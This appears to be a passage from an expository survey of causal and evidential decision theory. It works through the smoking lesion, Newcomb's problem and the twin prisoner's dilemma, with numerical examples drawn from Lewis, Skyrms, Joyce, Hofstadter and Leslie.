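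Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978), which had circulated since 1976, brought Stalnaker's idea to other philosophers. They started from the thought that someone weighing a major decision ought to ask, for each act, what would happen if she performed it. They called Jeffrey's quantity the act's value, *V*, and Stalnaker's its utility, *U*, names still in use. *U* measures how well the act serves the agent's goals, and they argued that it is the genuine expected utility.

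In most decisions *U* and *V* agree, and Stalnaker's account of conditionals helps to explain why. If the agent does perform *A*, the nearest world in which she performs it is the actual one, so *A* □→ *S* is true if *S* is true and false if it is not. It follows that

$$P(S \mid A) = P(A \mathrel{\Box\!\rightarrow} S \mid A)$$

If performing *A* is no evidence about whether the conditional is true, the right-hand side equals *P*(*A* □→ *S*), so Jeffrey's weights are the same as Stalnaker's. The weights can differ only when the act is evidence about what it would lead to.

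Gibbard and Harper's paper includes such a case. King David wants to send for Bathsheba, another man's wife, but fears a revolt. He believes that kings without charisma tend to act unjustly and to be overthrown, but that their unjust acts do not cause the revolts. Sending for her would be evidence that he lacks charisma and will face a revolt, but leaving her alone would not make one less likely. EDT recommends leaving her alone, and CDT recommends sending for her.

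### The smoking lesion

The best-known case of this kind is a simplified version of Fisher's hypothesis about smoking and cancer. In this version, a lesion tends to make people smoke and always causes cancer. Nobody without the lesion gets cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is worth 10 to the agent and cancer −1,000.

| | Lesion | No lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −990 | 10 |
| Abstain | −1,000 | 0 |

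Her credence that she has the lesion is 0.8 given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she abstains. Then

$$V(\text{smoke}) = 0.8 \times (-990) + 0.2 \times 10 = -790$$

$$V(\text{abstain}) = 0.2 \times (-1{,}000) + 0.8 \times 0 = -200$$

EDT therefore seems to tell her to abstain. To calculate *U* we need her plain credence *q* that she has the lesion, since she would have it, or not, whatever she did:

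$$U(\text{smoke}) = -990\,q + 10\,(1-q) = 10 - 1{,}000\,q$$

$$U(\text{abstain}) = -1{,}000\,q$$

Smoking is better by 10 for any *q*, but *q* depends on how likely she thinks she is to smoke. If she thinks it is as likely as not, *q* is 0.5 and the utilities of smoking and not smoking are −490 and −500. If she is 90% sure she will smoke, *q* is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 and the utilities are −730 and −740. Her expectations about her own choice change both utilities equally here, so they do not affect CDT's advice, though in other cases they do.

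*Rational Decision Theory (1983)*, a dissertation on the foundations of CDT, lists both the smoking gene case and Newcomb's problem among the "causal counterexamples" to theories like Jeffrey's. Causal theorists found the smoking case useful because it involves no predictor. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxers have to explain why one-boxers end up richer, but in the smoking case the abstainer gives up a pleasure and gains only a more hopeful view of her own health. Defenders of EDT reply with the tickle defence, which holds that the figures 0.8 and 0.2 would not be hers if she already knew how much she wanted to smoke.

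### Conditionals that reason from the act to the past

Whether *U* favours two-boxing depends on how we read the conditionals. Imagine that the predictor is infallible and that a player has taken both boxes and won $1,000. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* (2024), observes that many people can hear both of the following as true:

- If she had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, so she would have got $1,000,000.
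- If she had taken one box, the predictor would still have expected her to take two, so she would have got nothing.

The conditional on which she gets the million is a backtracking conditional. Anyone who accepts it reasons from a different act to the different past that would have led to it, as Craig did when he held God's accuracy fixed. Stalnaker's formula would again favor one-boxing if it used backtracking conditionals. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the probability that the box would have been full if she took one box would be 0.99, and the probability that it would have been full if she took both would be 0.01. *U* would then be $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, the same as *V*. The smoker could likewise reason that if she abstained, she would probably turn out never to have had the lesion.

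Causal theorists therefore allow only conditionals that hold fixed everything except the act and what it influences. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes the difference as one between subjunctive and indicative supposition. If we suppose subjunctively that Germany had built nuclear weapons in 1944, we imagine history as it was until shortly before, change as little as possible to give Germany the weapons, and conclude that Hitler would probably have used them. If we suppose indicatively that Germany did have the weapons, we conclude that something stopped Hitler from using them, perhaps sabotage, since we know that he did not. Conditional probability corresponds to indicative supposition and *U* to subjunctive supposition.

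Ordinary English allows both readings of "if she had taken one box", so usage can't show which one a decision-maker should rely on. Causal theorists exclude the backtracking reading because the agent wants to know what difference her choice would make, and it makes no difference to the prediction. A one-boxer who rejects that reason will not be persuaded by the conditionals. Stalnaker's formula makes the two-boxer's view precise and extends it to cases where dominance does not apply, but it adds no independent argument for taking both boxes.

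### Skyrms, Lewis and the choice of states

Stalnaker's formula also assumes that there is always a fact about which outcome an act would lead to. Gallow shows what can go wrong without that assumption. Suppose someone offers you a bet for $100 that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If you buy it, you will lose either $99 or $100. But if nobody is going to toss the coin unless you buy, perhaps it is neither true that the coin would land heads if you bought the bet nor true that it would land tails. Both conditionals then have probability zero, so the formula gives buying the bet a utility of zero and ranks it no worse than keeping your money.

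Brian Skyrms avoided the problem by doing without the conditionals, which he thought too ambiguous. In his version of the theory, published in 1980, the agent first lists the possible combinations of factors that she can't influence, *K*₁, *K*₂ and so on. Within each of these she applies Jeffrey's formula to the things she may influence, *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on. She then averages the results, using her plain credences in the *K*s:

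$$U(A) = \sum_i P(K_i) \sum_j P(C_j \mid K_i \wedge A)\,u(C_j \wedge K_i \wedge A)$$

The bet on the coin now comes out at 0.5 × (−99) + 0.5 × (−100) = −99.5, as it should.

The formula also handles a more realistic smoker, whose genes only raise her chance of cancer. In Jeffrey's version of Fisher's hypothesis, 30% of people have the bad form of the gene and a 20% risk of cancer, and the rest have a 1% risk. If we keep the utilities of 10 and −1,000, smoking is worth 10 − 200 = −190 to someone with the bad form and 10 − 10 = 0 to someone with the good form. Hence

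$$U(\text{smoke}) = 0.3 \times (-190) + 0.7 \times 0 = -57$$

$$U(\text{abstain}) = 0.3 \times (-200) + 0.7 \times (-10) = -67$$

Smoking again has the higher utility, by 10. But if smoking also raised the risk of cancer by two percentage points in both groups, *U*(smoke) would fall by 20 to −77, and under CDT she should abstain. CDT uses statistics about smokers and cancer, but it counts only the part of the difference in cancer rates that smoking causes.

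Lewis's version appeared in "Causal Decision Theory" (1981), in which he also compared the theories that others had proposed and argued that they had more in common than it seemed. His states are dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis is a complete statement of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on her present act. His formula is

$$U(A) = \sum_K P(K)\,u(K \wedge A)$$

where *u*(*K* ∧ *A*) is the news value of performing *A* when *K* is true. In Newcomb's problem there are two dependency hypotheses. According to one of them the player would get $1,000,000 from one box and $1,001,000 from both, and according to the other she would get nothing from one box and $1,000 from both. The student's repaired table, with its three columns, was already a table of dependency hypotheses.

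Rabinowicz (2009), in *Letters from Long Ago*, a paper based on his old correspondence with Lewis, explains why a causal theory can contain a news value without harm. An act can be good news without helping to bring about anything good, but only because it is evidence for one dependency hypothesis over another. Once we assume that a particular *K* is true, that evidence is screened off, and the act's news value depends only on what the act would bring about.

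Lewis's formula and Stalnaker's give the same answer when there is always a fact about what each act would lead to. Each *K* can then be a list of conditionals, one for each act. The probability of *A* □→ *S* is the total probability of the *K*s that include it, so summing over *K*s or over states gives the same expected utility. Where chance is involved, Lewis used lists of conditionals about what the chances of each outcome would be.

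The formula works only if the agent divides the possibilities in the right way, whereas Jeffrey's formula gives the same answer for any division. Suppose a player of Newcomb's problem uses the states "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong", with credences 0.99 and 0.01. The weighted average is 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000 for one-boxing and 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = $11,000 for two-boxing. She has used plain credences, as Lewis prescribed, but reached EDT's answer. Her mistake, like the student's in his first table, was to choose states that she can influence.

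States can also be useless even when the agent can't influence them. Suppose the player divides the possibilities by whether it is raining in Lima. Her choice doesn't affect the weather, but the weather doesn't settle what is in the box, so the news value of one-boxing is $990,000 in both states and therefore on average. She needs states that she can't influence and that settle how everything she cares about depends on her act, so she must have beliefs about causes before she can draw up the table. Savage faced a similar difficulty, which Jeffrey's theory avoids. Lewis granted that the non-causal theory was simpler, but thought cases like Newcomb's problem showed that it sometimes gives the wrong answer.

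Lewis's formula has another gap, because it leaves *U* undefined when the player is certain that the predictor is right. Her credence that she takes one box and finds it empty is then zero, so calculating the news value of that combination would mean dividing by zero. Lewis answered that nobody should be so certain. According to Rabinowicz, he objected to absolute certainty because he thought it amounts to a resolution never to change one's mind, whatever happens.

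### Two ways of supposing, and Joyce's theorem

Howard Sobel and James Joyce stated the causal theory in a form that makes it easy to compare with EDT. Suppose that a player thinks she is as likely to take one box as two, and that the predictor is right 99% of the time. She divides her credence among four possible worlds, shown here with what happens to each figure when she supposes that she takes one box:

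| World | Her credence | Conditional on taking one box | Imaged on taking one box |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, full | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| One box, empty | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Two boxes, full | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Two boxes, empty | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |

To get the conditional probabilities, she deletes the worlds in which she takes two boxes and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Imaging instead moves the credence of each two-box world to the world that would have been actual if she had taken one box, which is the one with the same contents in the opaque box. The 0.005 for "two boxes, full" goes to "one box, full", and the 0.495 for "two boxes, empty" goes to "one box, empty". One-boxing has an expected value of $990,000 (*V*) in the conditional column and $500,000 (*U*) in the imaged column. Imaging on taking both boxes gives $501,000.

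Both theories therefore fit one formula. If we write *P*(*w* ‖ *A*) for the probability of a world *w* on the supposition that the agent performs *A*, then an act's expected utility is

$$\sum_w P(w \parallel A)\,u(w)$$

and EDT and CDT differ only over the kind of supposition.

Joyce used this common form in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999) to prove a representation theorem. Such a theorem sets out conditions on an agent's preferences, for example that if she prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C*, then she prefers *A* to *C*. It then shows that anyone who meets the conditions chooses as though she had credences and utilities and were maximizing the value of a certain formula. EDT already had such a theorem, from Bolker's work, but CDT had none until Brad Armendt supplied one in the 1980s. Armendt explained that he wanted to put CDT on an equal footing with its competitors.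 Joyce's theorem is more general and yields EDT or CDT depending on how one interprets the probabilities in the formula.

A theorem that covers both theories can't show which is right, but it does remove one reason for preferring EDT, which was that only Jeffrey's theory had this kind of foundation. Joyce chose the causal reading for a different reason, which resembles Gibbard and Harper's. He held that to evaluate an act is to ask what would happen if one performed it.

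### Acts as interventions

Statisticians face a similar problem when they have data on who smokes and who gets cancer, and want to know what would happen if people stopped smoking. One of their tools is the causal graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second. Here, arrows run from the lesion to smoking and from the lesion to cancer. To work out the effect of making people smoke, we erase the arrow that runs into smoking, set smoking to "yes" for everyone, and leave the rest of the graph unchanged. This is called an intervention. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose book *Causality* appeared in 2000, writes it as *do*(*a*), to distinguish setting a variable to *a* from observing that it is *a*. Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour had applied the idea to decision theory in 1994. On their approach, a CDT agent treats her own act as an intervention.

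A recent statement of the approach is *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (June 2026), by the biostatistician Sjölander. He replaces the drawing with a set of equations, one for each variable, that give the variable as a function of its causes and a random term standing for everything else. A particular agent is a particular set of values for the random terms. An intervention replaces the equation for the act with a constant. EDT maximizes *E*(*U* | *A* = *a*), the average utility of the people who in fact do *a*, while CDT maximizes *E*(*U*(*a*)), the average utility there would be if everyone did *a*.

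The smoking lesion shows the difference between the two averages. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people smoke, and that 400 of the smokers and 100 of the abstainers have the lesion. The smokers' average utility is −790 and the abstainers' is −200. If we made all 1,000 smoke, 500 would still have the lesion, so the average would be 10 − 500 = −490. If we stopped everyone from smoking, it would be −500.

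Sjölander objects to the older versions because conditionals are hard to interpret without a model of the underlying process. The graph is an improvement, because anyone can check which arrows it contains. But somebody still has to decide which arrows to draw, and that requires the same causal judgements as choosing the right *K*s. Sjölander's graph of Newcomb's problem omits an arrow from the act to the prediction because the prediction comes first, and without that arrow CDT takes both boxes.

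A choice also may not be an intervention. An intervention comes from outside and cuts the act off from its usual causes, but the player's choice comes from her own deliberation, and the predictor may have based his prediction on the same traits that shape her choice. In Sjölander's model, the decision theory that a person follows is a separate variable with an arrow to the prediction. Making everybody adopt a different theory can therefore change what is in the boxes, even though changing only their acts can't.

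He also proposes a new theory, personal decision theory, because he thinks an individual shouldn't maximize an average over a population. Suppose that 60% of people would be better off smoking and 40% would be worse off, by the same amount. By his definition, CDT agents who know these figures all smoke, whereas each follower of personal decision theory does what is best for herself. However, the credences in Lewis's formula belong to one agent and reflect whatever she knows about herself, so under Lewis's theory someone who knew she was in the 40% would already abstain. Sjölander suspects that other authors may have had this in mind all along. He proves that his theory does best under certain assumptions, but one of them is that each follower knows exactly what every act would bring her, in which case she wouldn't need probabilities.

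### Where the versions part

Lewis thought that causal decision theorists differed mainly in emphasis and formulation. Rabinowicz, then a young supporter of the theory, found this too conciliatory, and in 1982 he sent Lewis a paper about a case in which Lewis's version and Sobel's disagree. An agent believes that an act would start a process with a 50% chance of success, but she has a hunch that the process will succeed if she performs the act. Suppose a ticket costs $60 and pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads, and her credence in heads, given that she buys the ticket, is 0.7. Sobel's formula uses the chance, so buying the ticket is worth $50 − $60 = −$10 to her. Lewis's formula uses her credences given each dependency hypothesis, which include the hunch, so buying it is worth $70 − $60 = $10.

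Rabinowicz argued that Lewis could not ignore such hunches on the grounds that they are irrational, because Lewis believed that decision theory should advise people on the basis of the beliefs they have, rational or not. Lewis didn't try to dismiss them this way. He had no firm view about people who seem to foresee the results of chance processes, and considered them a much harder problem for decision theory than Newcomb's. He answered Rabinowicz's paper with three typed pages. Rabinowicz replied with thirteen handwritten pages and received no further response.

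Joyce raised a different difficulty, which is that some chances may be indeterminate. He thought, for example, that if you had one more child than you will ever actually have, nothing in the actual world would settle the chance of her becoming a dentist. But Lewis's dependency hypotheses have to specify what the chances would be under each act. Joyce's theory requires less, because it lets the agent's probability for an outcome, on the supposition that she acts, fall anywhere within limits set by whatever chances are determinate. Lewis had written "let us cross that bridge if we come to it" about indeterminate chances, having noticed that they would make his approach differ from Sobel's.

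These disagreements arise only in unusual cases. In Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion, all the versions recommend taking both boxes and smoking.

### Whether "causal" is the right name

In 2023 Brian Hedden argued for Stalnaker's formula, which he calls counterfactual decision theory and does not consider really causal. He contrasts it with causal decision theory "properly so-called", giving Lewis's and Skyrms's theories as examples. Gallow's paper replies to him.

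In one of Hedden's cases, you want a window broken, and someone else has already thrown a rock that will break it. If you make the effort to throw a rock too, yours will knock the other one aside and break the window instead. You obviously shouldn't bother, and every version of CDT gives this verdict, since the window will break either way. But if you did throw, the breaking of the window would be an effect of your throw. Hedden concludes that a theory that tells people to choose the act with the best effects would give the wrong advice here, and that existing versions of CDT do not follow that idea.

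Gallow agrees with Hedden about the window but not about the name. He distinguishes what an act causes from what an agent influences. Your throw would cause the window to break, and you would have to pay for it, but whether you throw has no influence on whether it breaks. He argues that Lewis, Skyrms and the others nearly always meant influence, although they sometimes wrote carelessly about effects. Influence is also a causal relation, so the name can stay. The case does show that the usual slogan about the best expected consequences is slightly inaccurate, because CDT compares what would happen if the agent performed each act, and in the window case this differs from comparing the acts' effects.

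Hedden also asks about acts that a person values as ends in themselves. Suppose you want to go for a walk, and you also hope that the dinner somebody has already prepared includes cake rather than jello. Going for a walk doesn't cause itself, so a causal theory might seem to leave out its value. Gallow replies that Lewis's formula assigns utilities to combinations of acts and states, so it counts the walk's value automatically. With a utility of 2 for the walk, 2 for the cake, and an even chance of cake, walking has an expected utility of ½ × 4 + ½ × 2 = 3, and staying at home has ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1.

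Hedden's remaining case is harder and divides causal theorists. You must take one of two bets on *Q*, the proposition that the initial state of the universe and the laws of nature together entail that you take bet A. You are almost certain that the laws are deterministic.

| | *Q* is true | *Q* is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | win $1 | lose $10 |
| Bet B | (impossible) | lose $1 |

If you take A, *Q* is almost certainly true and you win a dollar, but if you take B, *Q* is false and you lose one, so A seems the obvious choice. Hedden suggests that Lewis would have to use *Q* and its negation as his dependency hypotheses, since nobody can influence the initial state of the universe or the laws. The table would then contain a combination that can't occur and so has no utility. Gallow answers that *Q* can't be a dependency hypothesis, because *Q* is true if you take A but would have been false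 if you had taken B.

What CDT recommends depends on what would have been different if you had chosen otherwise. Some philosophers think that the initial state of the universe would have differed in microscopic ways. Then A would have paid $1 whenever you took it, and every version of CDT recommends A. Lewis thought instead that the past would have been the same until just before the choice, when a tiny violation of the actual laws would have occurred. In that case, as Gallow reads him, if you in fact take B, then had you taken A the laws would not have entailed it, and you would have lost $10. So with credence *q* that you will take A,

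$$U(\text{A}) = q \times 1 + (1-q) \times (-10) = 11q - 10, \qquad U(\text{B}) = -1$$

and A is better only if *q* is above 9/11, or about 0.82. Someone who starts out undecided, with *q* at 0.5, gets −4.5 for A and −1 for B. The theory tells her to take a bet that she is certain to lose, although she is almost certain that she would win the other one if she took it. In *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, Gallow develops an account of conditionals on which neither the laws nor the initial state would have been different.

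## The prisoner's dilemma between twins, 1979–1991

An act is evidence about a prediction in Newcomb's problem and about a lesion in the smoking case. In the prisoner's dilemma, it can be evidence about what another person facing the same choice will do. Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood of the RAND Corporation discovered the dilemma in 1950, and Albert Tucker named it, as the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter recounts in *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation* (1983).

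Badici (2023) gives a typical version of the dilemma in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*. Two prisoners in separate cells must each decide whether to confess. If neither confesses, each gets one year in prison, and if both confess, each gets nine. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets ten years. Confessing saves a prisoner one year whatever the other does, so it is dominant. Yet if both follow this reasoning, they serve nine years each when they could have served one.

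In the game's general terms, staying silent is cooperating and confessing is defecting. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, the only outcome from which neither player could gain by changing his choice alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* suggests that Flood and Dresher were interested in the game because they thought it showed that a Nash equilibrium is not always a game's natural solution.

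### Lewis's argument that the two problems are one

Nozick had described a prisoner's dilemma between twins in 1969, and Steven Brams called the dilemma a "symmetricized" Newcomb's problem in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma* (1975). In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), Lewis made the stronger claim that the dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each player.

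Lewis began by changing the payoffs. Two players, Ann and Ben, are in separate rooms. Each may take $1,000 or leave it, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other leaves their own $1,000.

| | Ben leaves his $1,000 | Ben takes his $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann leaves her $1,000 | $1,000,000 each | Ann $0, Ben $1,001,000 |
| Ann takes her $1,000 | Ann $1,001,000, Ben $0 | $1,000 each |

Taking the $1,000 is defecting, and this is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Ann's winnings are also the same as in Newcomb's problem, except that they depend on Ben's choice rather than on a prediction. Lewis argued that this difference doesn't matter.

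As Nozick had already noted, the predictor could make his prediction before, during or after the player's choice, as long as she can't influence whether she gets the million.

Nobody has to make a prediction, either. A computer could run a process whose result would justify a prediction about Ann, then automatically release or withhold the million. Ann would face the same decision whether or not anyone drew a conclusion about her from the result.

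The best process of this kind is a simulation, in which we put a replica of Ann in a replica of her situation and see whether it takes its $1,000. Lewis allowed many sorts of replica, from an atom-for-atom duplicate to a pattern of beads on an abacus. The replica can be a poor one, because EDT and CDT disagree even when the predictor does only slightly better than chance. The easiest replica of Ann to find is another person in the same situation, such as Ben. His choice is therefore a process that could predict hers, and whether she gets her million depends on it.

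Lewis wanted to answer people who refused to draw any lesson from Newcomb's problem because it was so unlike real life. He wrote that prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life".

### How similar the players must be for EDT to cooperate

Let *r* be the probability that Ben chooses as Ann does, and suppose it is the same whichever choice she makes. Since her possible winnings are those of Newcomb's problem, *V* is the same too, and under EDT she should leave the $1,000 if *r* is above 0.5005. Lewis's condition is more general because it allows the two probabilities of a match to differ. With his prizes, only their average has to be above 0.5005. Suppose Ben would take the money with probability 0.9 given that Ann takes hers, but would leave it with probability only 0.2 given that she leaves hers. The average is 0.55, so she should still leave the money under EDT, since leaving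 is worth $200,000 and taking is worth $101,000.

Other payoffs give other thresholds. Let *T* be the payoff for defecting when the other player cooperates, *R* the payoff when both cooperate, *P* the payoff when both defect, and *S* the payoff for cooperating when the other defects. In a prisoner's dilemma *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*. EDT recommends cooperating if

$$rR + (1-r)S > rP + (1-r)T, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad r > \frac{T-S}{(T-S)+(R-P)}$$

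If the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and *r* is the probability that the twins make the same choice, cooperating is worth 3*r* and defecting is worth 5 − 4*r*. Cooperating is therefore worth more only when *r* is above 5/7, or about 0.71.

| *T*, *R*, *P*, *S* | EDT cooperates if *r* is above |
|---|---|
| $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000, $0 | 0.5005 |
| 0, 1, 9 and 10 years in prison | 0.556 |
| $5, $3, $1, $0 | 0.714 |
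| $2,100, $1,100, $1,000, $0 | 0.955 |

The last row uses the prizes from one of Badici's cases. With those prizes, cooperation gains the players very little, so EDT recommends it only if they are very likely to make the same choice.

Howard Sobel pointed out in 1985 that it isn't enough for Ann to be confident that she and Ben will do the same thing. Suppose, for example, that she is 99% sure that she will take the money and, on separate grounds, 99% sure that Ben will. She is then about 98% sure that they will match. But her choice is no evidence about his, so if she leaves her $1,000, the probability that he leaves his is still 0.01. Leaving is worth $10,000 and taking is worth $11,000, so she should take the money according to both EDT and CDT. Sobel concluded that some prisoner's dilemmas are not Newcomb problems. Badici replies that Lewis's replicas must reason alike, not just be likely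 to make the same choice.

### Why CDT defects against an exact copy

CDT recommends defecting no matter how similar the players are. Let *p* be Ann's credence that Ben leaves his $1,000. For every value of *p*, taking her $1,000 is worth $1,000 more than leaving it, as two-boxing was compared with one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating is worth 3*p* and defecting is worth 1 + 4*p*, so defecting is also better for every *p*.

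If Ben is an exact copy of Ann, *p* should depend on what she expects to do. If she expects to take her $1,000, she should expect him to take his, so *p* will be close to 0. If she expects to leave it, *p* will be close to 1. But her choice doesn't affect Ben's, so whatever she expects, she gets $1,000 more by taking the money. Lewis said he would take it "no matter how much alike the two partners may be", just as he would take both of Newcomb's boxes however reliable the predictor was.

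Two copies who both follow CDT will therefore get $1,000 each, while two who both follow EDT will get $1,000,000 each. A causal theorist can admit that Ann would be delighted to learn that she was going to cooperate. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's terms, cooperating is "auspicious but not efficacious". (Functional decision theory, a later non-causal theory, also has copies cooperate.)

### Hofstadter's letter to twenty friends

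Hofstadter was unhappy with the argument for defecting. For his June 1983 *Scientific American* column (reprinted in *Metamagical Themas*, 1985), he wrote to twenty friends and asked each to reply with C, for cooperate, or D, for defect. Each reply would count as a move against all nineteen others. Two cooperators would get $3 each, two defectors would get $1 each, and a defector matched with a cooperator would get $5 while the cooperator got nothing. The magazine would provide the money. If everyone cooperated, each would get $57, and if everyone defected, each would get $19. A lone defector would get $95. Hofstadter told them not to consult one another and to try only to make as much money as possible for themselves.

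If *k* of the other players cooperate, a cooperator gets 3*k* dollars and a defector gets 5*k* + (19 − *k*), or 19 + 4*k*. Someone who switches from C to D while the others' choices stay the same therefore gains at least $19.

Five of the first seven replies that Hofstadter describes were defections. The physicist Sidney Nagel had lost sleep over the problem. He wanted to cooperate but couldn't justify it, since his choice wouldn't affect the others' and he might as well treat theirs as fixed. Martin Gardner said the problem was like Newcomb's paradox and defected with regret. Robert Axelrod, who was known for showing how well cooperative strategies do in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, saw no reason to cooperate in a single round. One of the two cooperators had tossed a coin. Hofstadter had hoped for a different result, and he wrote that nearly everyone had missed the crucial step in the reasoning.

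Hofstadter argued that valid reasoning leads everyone to the same conclusion. A schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California will both get 39 if they divide 507 by 13, although neither influences the other. If there is a rational answer to the letter, all rational players will find it, so they will all choose C or all choose D. A player who sees this will choose C, because she gets $57 if everyone chooses C and only $19 if everyone chooses D. Hofstadter called players who reason this way superrational.

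Nagel could accept that all rational players will choose alike and still say that they will all defect, because defecting is rational, and that this is unfortunate for them. Hofstadter gets from the premise that players choose alike to the conclusion that they should cooperate only by letting each player choose between everyone cooperating and everyone defecting, as if she could decide for everyone. A causal theorist denies that she faces this choice.

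### How superrationality differs from EDT

EDT also recommends cooperation to Hofstadter's ideal players, but it doesn't assume that they reason identically. Its recommendation depends on how strongly one player's choice is evidence about the others' choices, and that evidence may fall short of certainty. Hofstadter himself asked how far his own choice could inform him about other people's. For ideally rational players, he stipulated that all would choose alike, which amounts to setting *r* at 1. The threshold then no longer matters, because mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection in any prisoner's dilemma.

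The difference matters for real players. Suppose someone who receives the letter thinks it equally likely that 80% of people would cooperate or that only 20% would. Her own choice is then evidence about which is true, just as the first toss of a coin is evidence about its bias. If she cooperates, the probability that any other player cooperates is 0.68, and if she defects, the probability that any other player defects is also 0.68. Against each opponent, cooperating has an expected value of 3 × 0.68 = $2.04 and defecting 5 − 4 × 0.68 = $2.28, so she should defect according to EDT. With Lewis's prizes, the same evidence would support cooperating, since leaving the $1,000 would have an expected value of $680,000 and taking it $321,000.

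One contributor to the forum discussion *Hofstadter's Superrationality* suggests a compromise in which a player estimates how many of the others are, like her, reasoning about everyone's reasoning. She then chooses as if for that whole group and treats the remaining players' choices as independent of hers. In Hofstadter's game, if everyone outside the group defects, cooperating earns more when at least seven of the other nineteen players belong to it. With seven, cooperating yields 7 × $3 = $21, while defecting yields 7 × $1 + 12 × $1 = $19. With six, cooperating yields $18 and defecting still yields $19. The contributor thinks that defecting was the right choice in 1983, because Hofstadter's friends had not reasoned in this way.

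### Leslie's double

In *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* (1991), the philosopher John Leslie asked how it would feel to face a perfect replica of oneself. A man crossing a plain comes to what looks like an enormous mirror, pushes his hand against it and touches flesh. The universe is symmetrical and deterministic, and the figure in front of him is his double. If he throws a stone and kills a bird, his double kills one too.

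Although the man's throw doesn't cause the second bird's death, it guarantees that his double throws too. Leslie called this quasi-causing the double's throw. He insisted that it was more than having evidence, because if the man were to throw, his double *would* throw. He thought quasi-causation should count in decisions just as causation does, since it guarantees results equally well.

As with Craig's infallible predictor, whether that conditional is true depends on what we hold fixed. Leslie holds fixed the symmetry of the universe, while causal theorists hold fixed what the double does, because the man's throw does not influence it. Leslie's claim that the man's throw does more than provide evidence therefore depends on a reading of the conditional that causal theorists reject.

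Leslie had another argument, which does not depend on perfect symmetry. A prisoner watches a computer replica of himself on a screen. When he bites his tongue and waves his arms about, the replica does the same. Leslie asked whether the prisoner would really press the button marked "confess" because confessing is better whatever the replica does. He compared this with a case where an actor tries to copy the prisoner and occasionally fails. A table of the four outcomes makes confessing look dominant there too, although everyone agrees that dominance reasoning would be a mistake. The comparison shows how easily such a table can mislead, but it doesn't refute Lewis, because CDT distinguishes between the actor, whom the prisoner influences, and the replica, which he doesn't.

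Leslie did not treat every correlation as quasi-causation. If a gene produced both smoking and a disease, a man who chose to smoke might quasi-cause his identical twin to smoke, but he would not quasi-cause either of them to have the gene or the disease. Leslie could therefore recommend cooperating with a replica without telling the smoker to quit. Under EDT, by contrast, evidence about genes counts in the same way as evidence about other people's choices. But Leslie's restriction needs more defence than he gave it. The twins behave alike because they have the same genes. If we may suppose that one twin would have behaved differently had the other done so, it is hard to see why we may not also suppose that their genes would have been different.

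Leslie applied the idea to voting. A single vote almost never decides an American presidential election, but a voter's decision to turn out may be evidence about people who resemble her. Suppose it raises the probability of voting by one in ten thousand for each of three million similar supporters, which amounts to 300 extra votes on average. Leslie admitted that some of the people most like her in their willingness to turn out would vote for the other party, which reduces the benefit. He also suggested that people separated by centuries could quasi-cause one another's actions, and later writers have applied similar reasoning to cooperation with agents in distant parts of the universe.

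### Whether real players are similar enough

Leslie argued that two people need only behave alike for one to count as the other's replica, even though no two brains are alike in detail. He pointed out that people who went to the same kind of school or live in the same kind of institution often behave in strikingly similar ways. He added that the required likeness can be tiny. If confessing gained a prisoner only one minute on top of a million minutes of freedom, *r* would only need to exceed 0.5000005. This reply works best when cooperation is worth far more than the temptation to defect. It is much weaker at Hofstadter's payoffs, where a stranger would have to match the player's choice more than 71% of the time.

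José Luis Bermúdez argued in 2013 that greater similarity creates a different problem. In Badici's account of the objection, the dilemma can be a Newcomb problem only if each player is highly confident that the other is similar enough to serve as a simulation of her. But then she can't take seriously the two outcomes in which they choose differently. That leaves only mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and a player with just those two outcomes to consider is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma.

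Badici answers that Lewis never required high confidence. Suppose *r* is 0.6. Ann then gives a probability of 0.4 to the two of them choosing differently, so all four outcomes are serious possibilities, but EDT and CDT still disagree because *r* is above 0.5005. *There are replicas and replicas* (Céspedes 2013) also defends Lewis against the objection. Even when *r* is close to 1, the objection doesn't separate the two problems, since a very reliable predictor makes two of the four outcomes in Newcomb's problem equally hard to take seriously.

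Bermúdez later argued that the prisoner's dilemma is a game between two players, whereas Newcomb's predictor has no preferences among the outcomes and doesn't really choose. Badici replies that a predictor presumably prefers to be right. That preference would not by itself put him in a prisoner's dilemma with the chooser, because he would be just as pleased to predict two-boxing correctly as one-boxing. Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, found that only some versions are dilemmas between the chooser and the predictor. But Lewis's claim doesn't require the predictor to be a player, because the players in his two side-by-side Newcomb problems are Ann and Ben, and each one's choice serves as the prediction in the other's problem.

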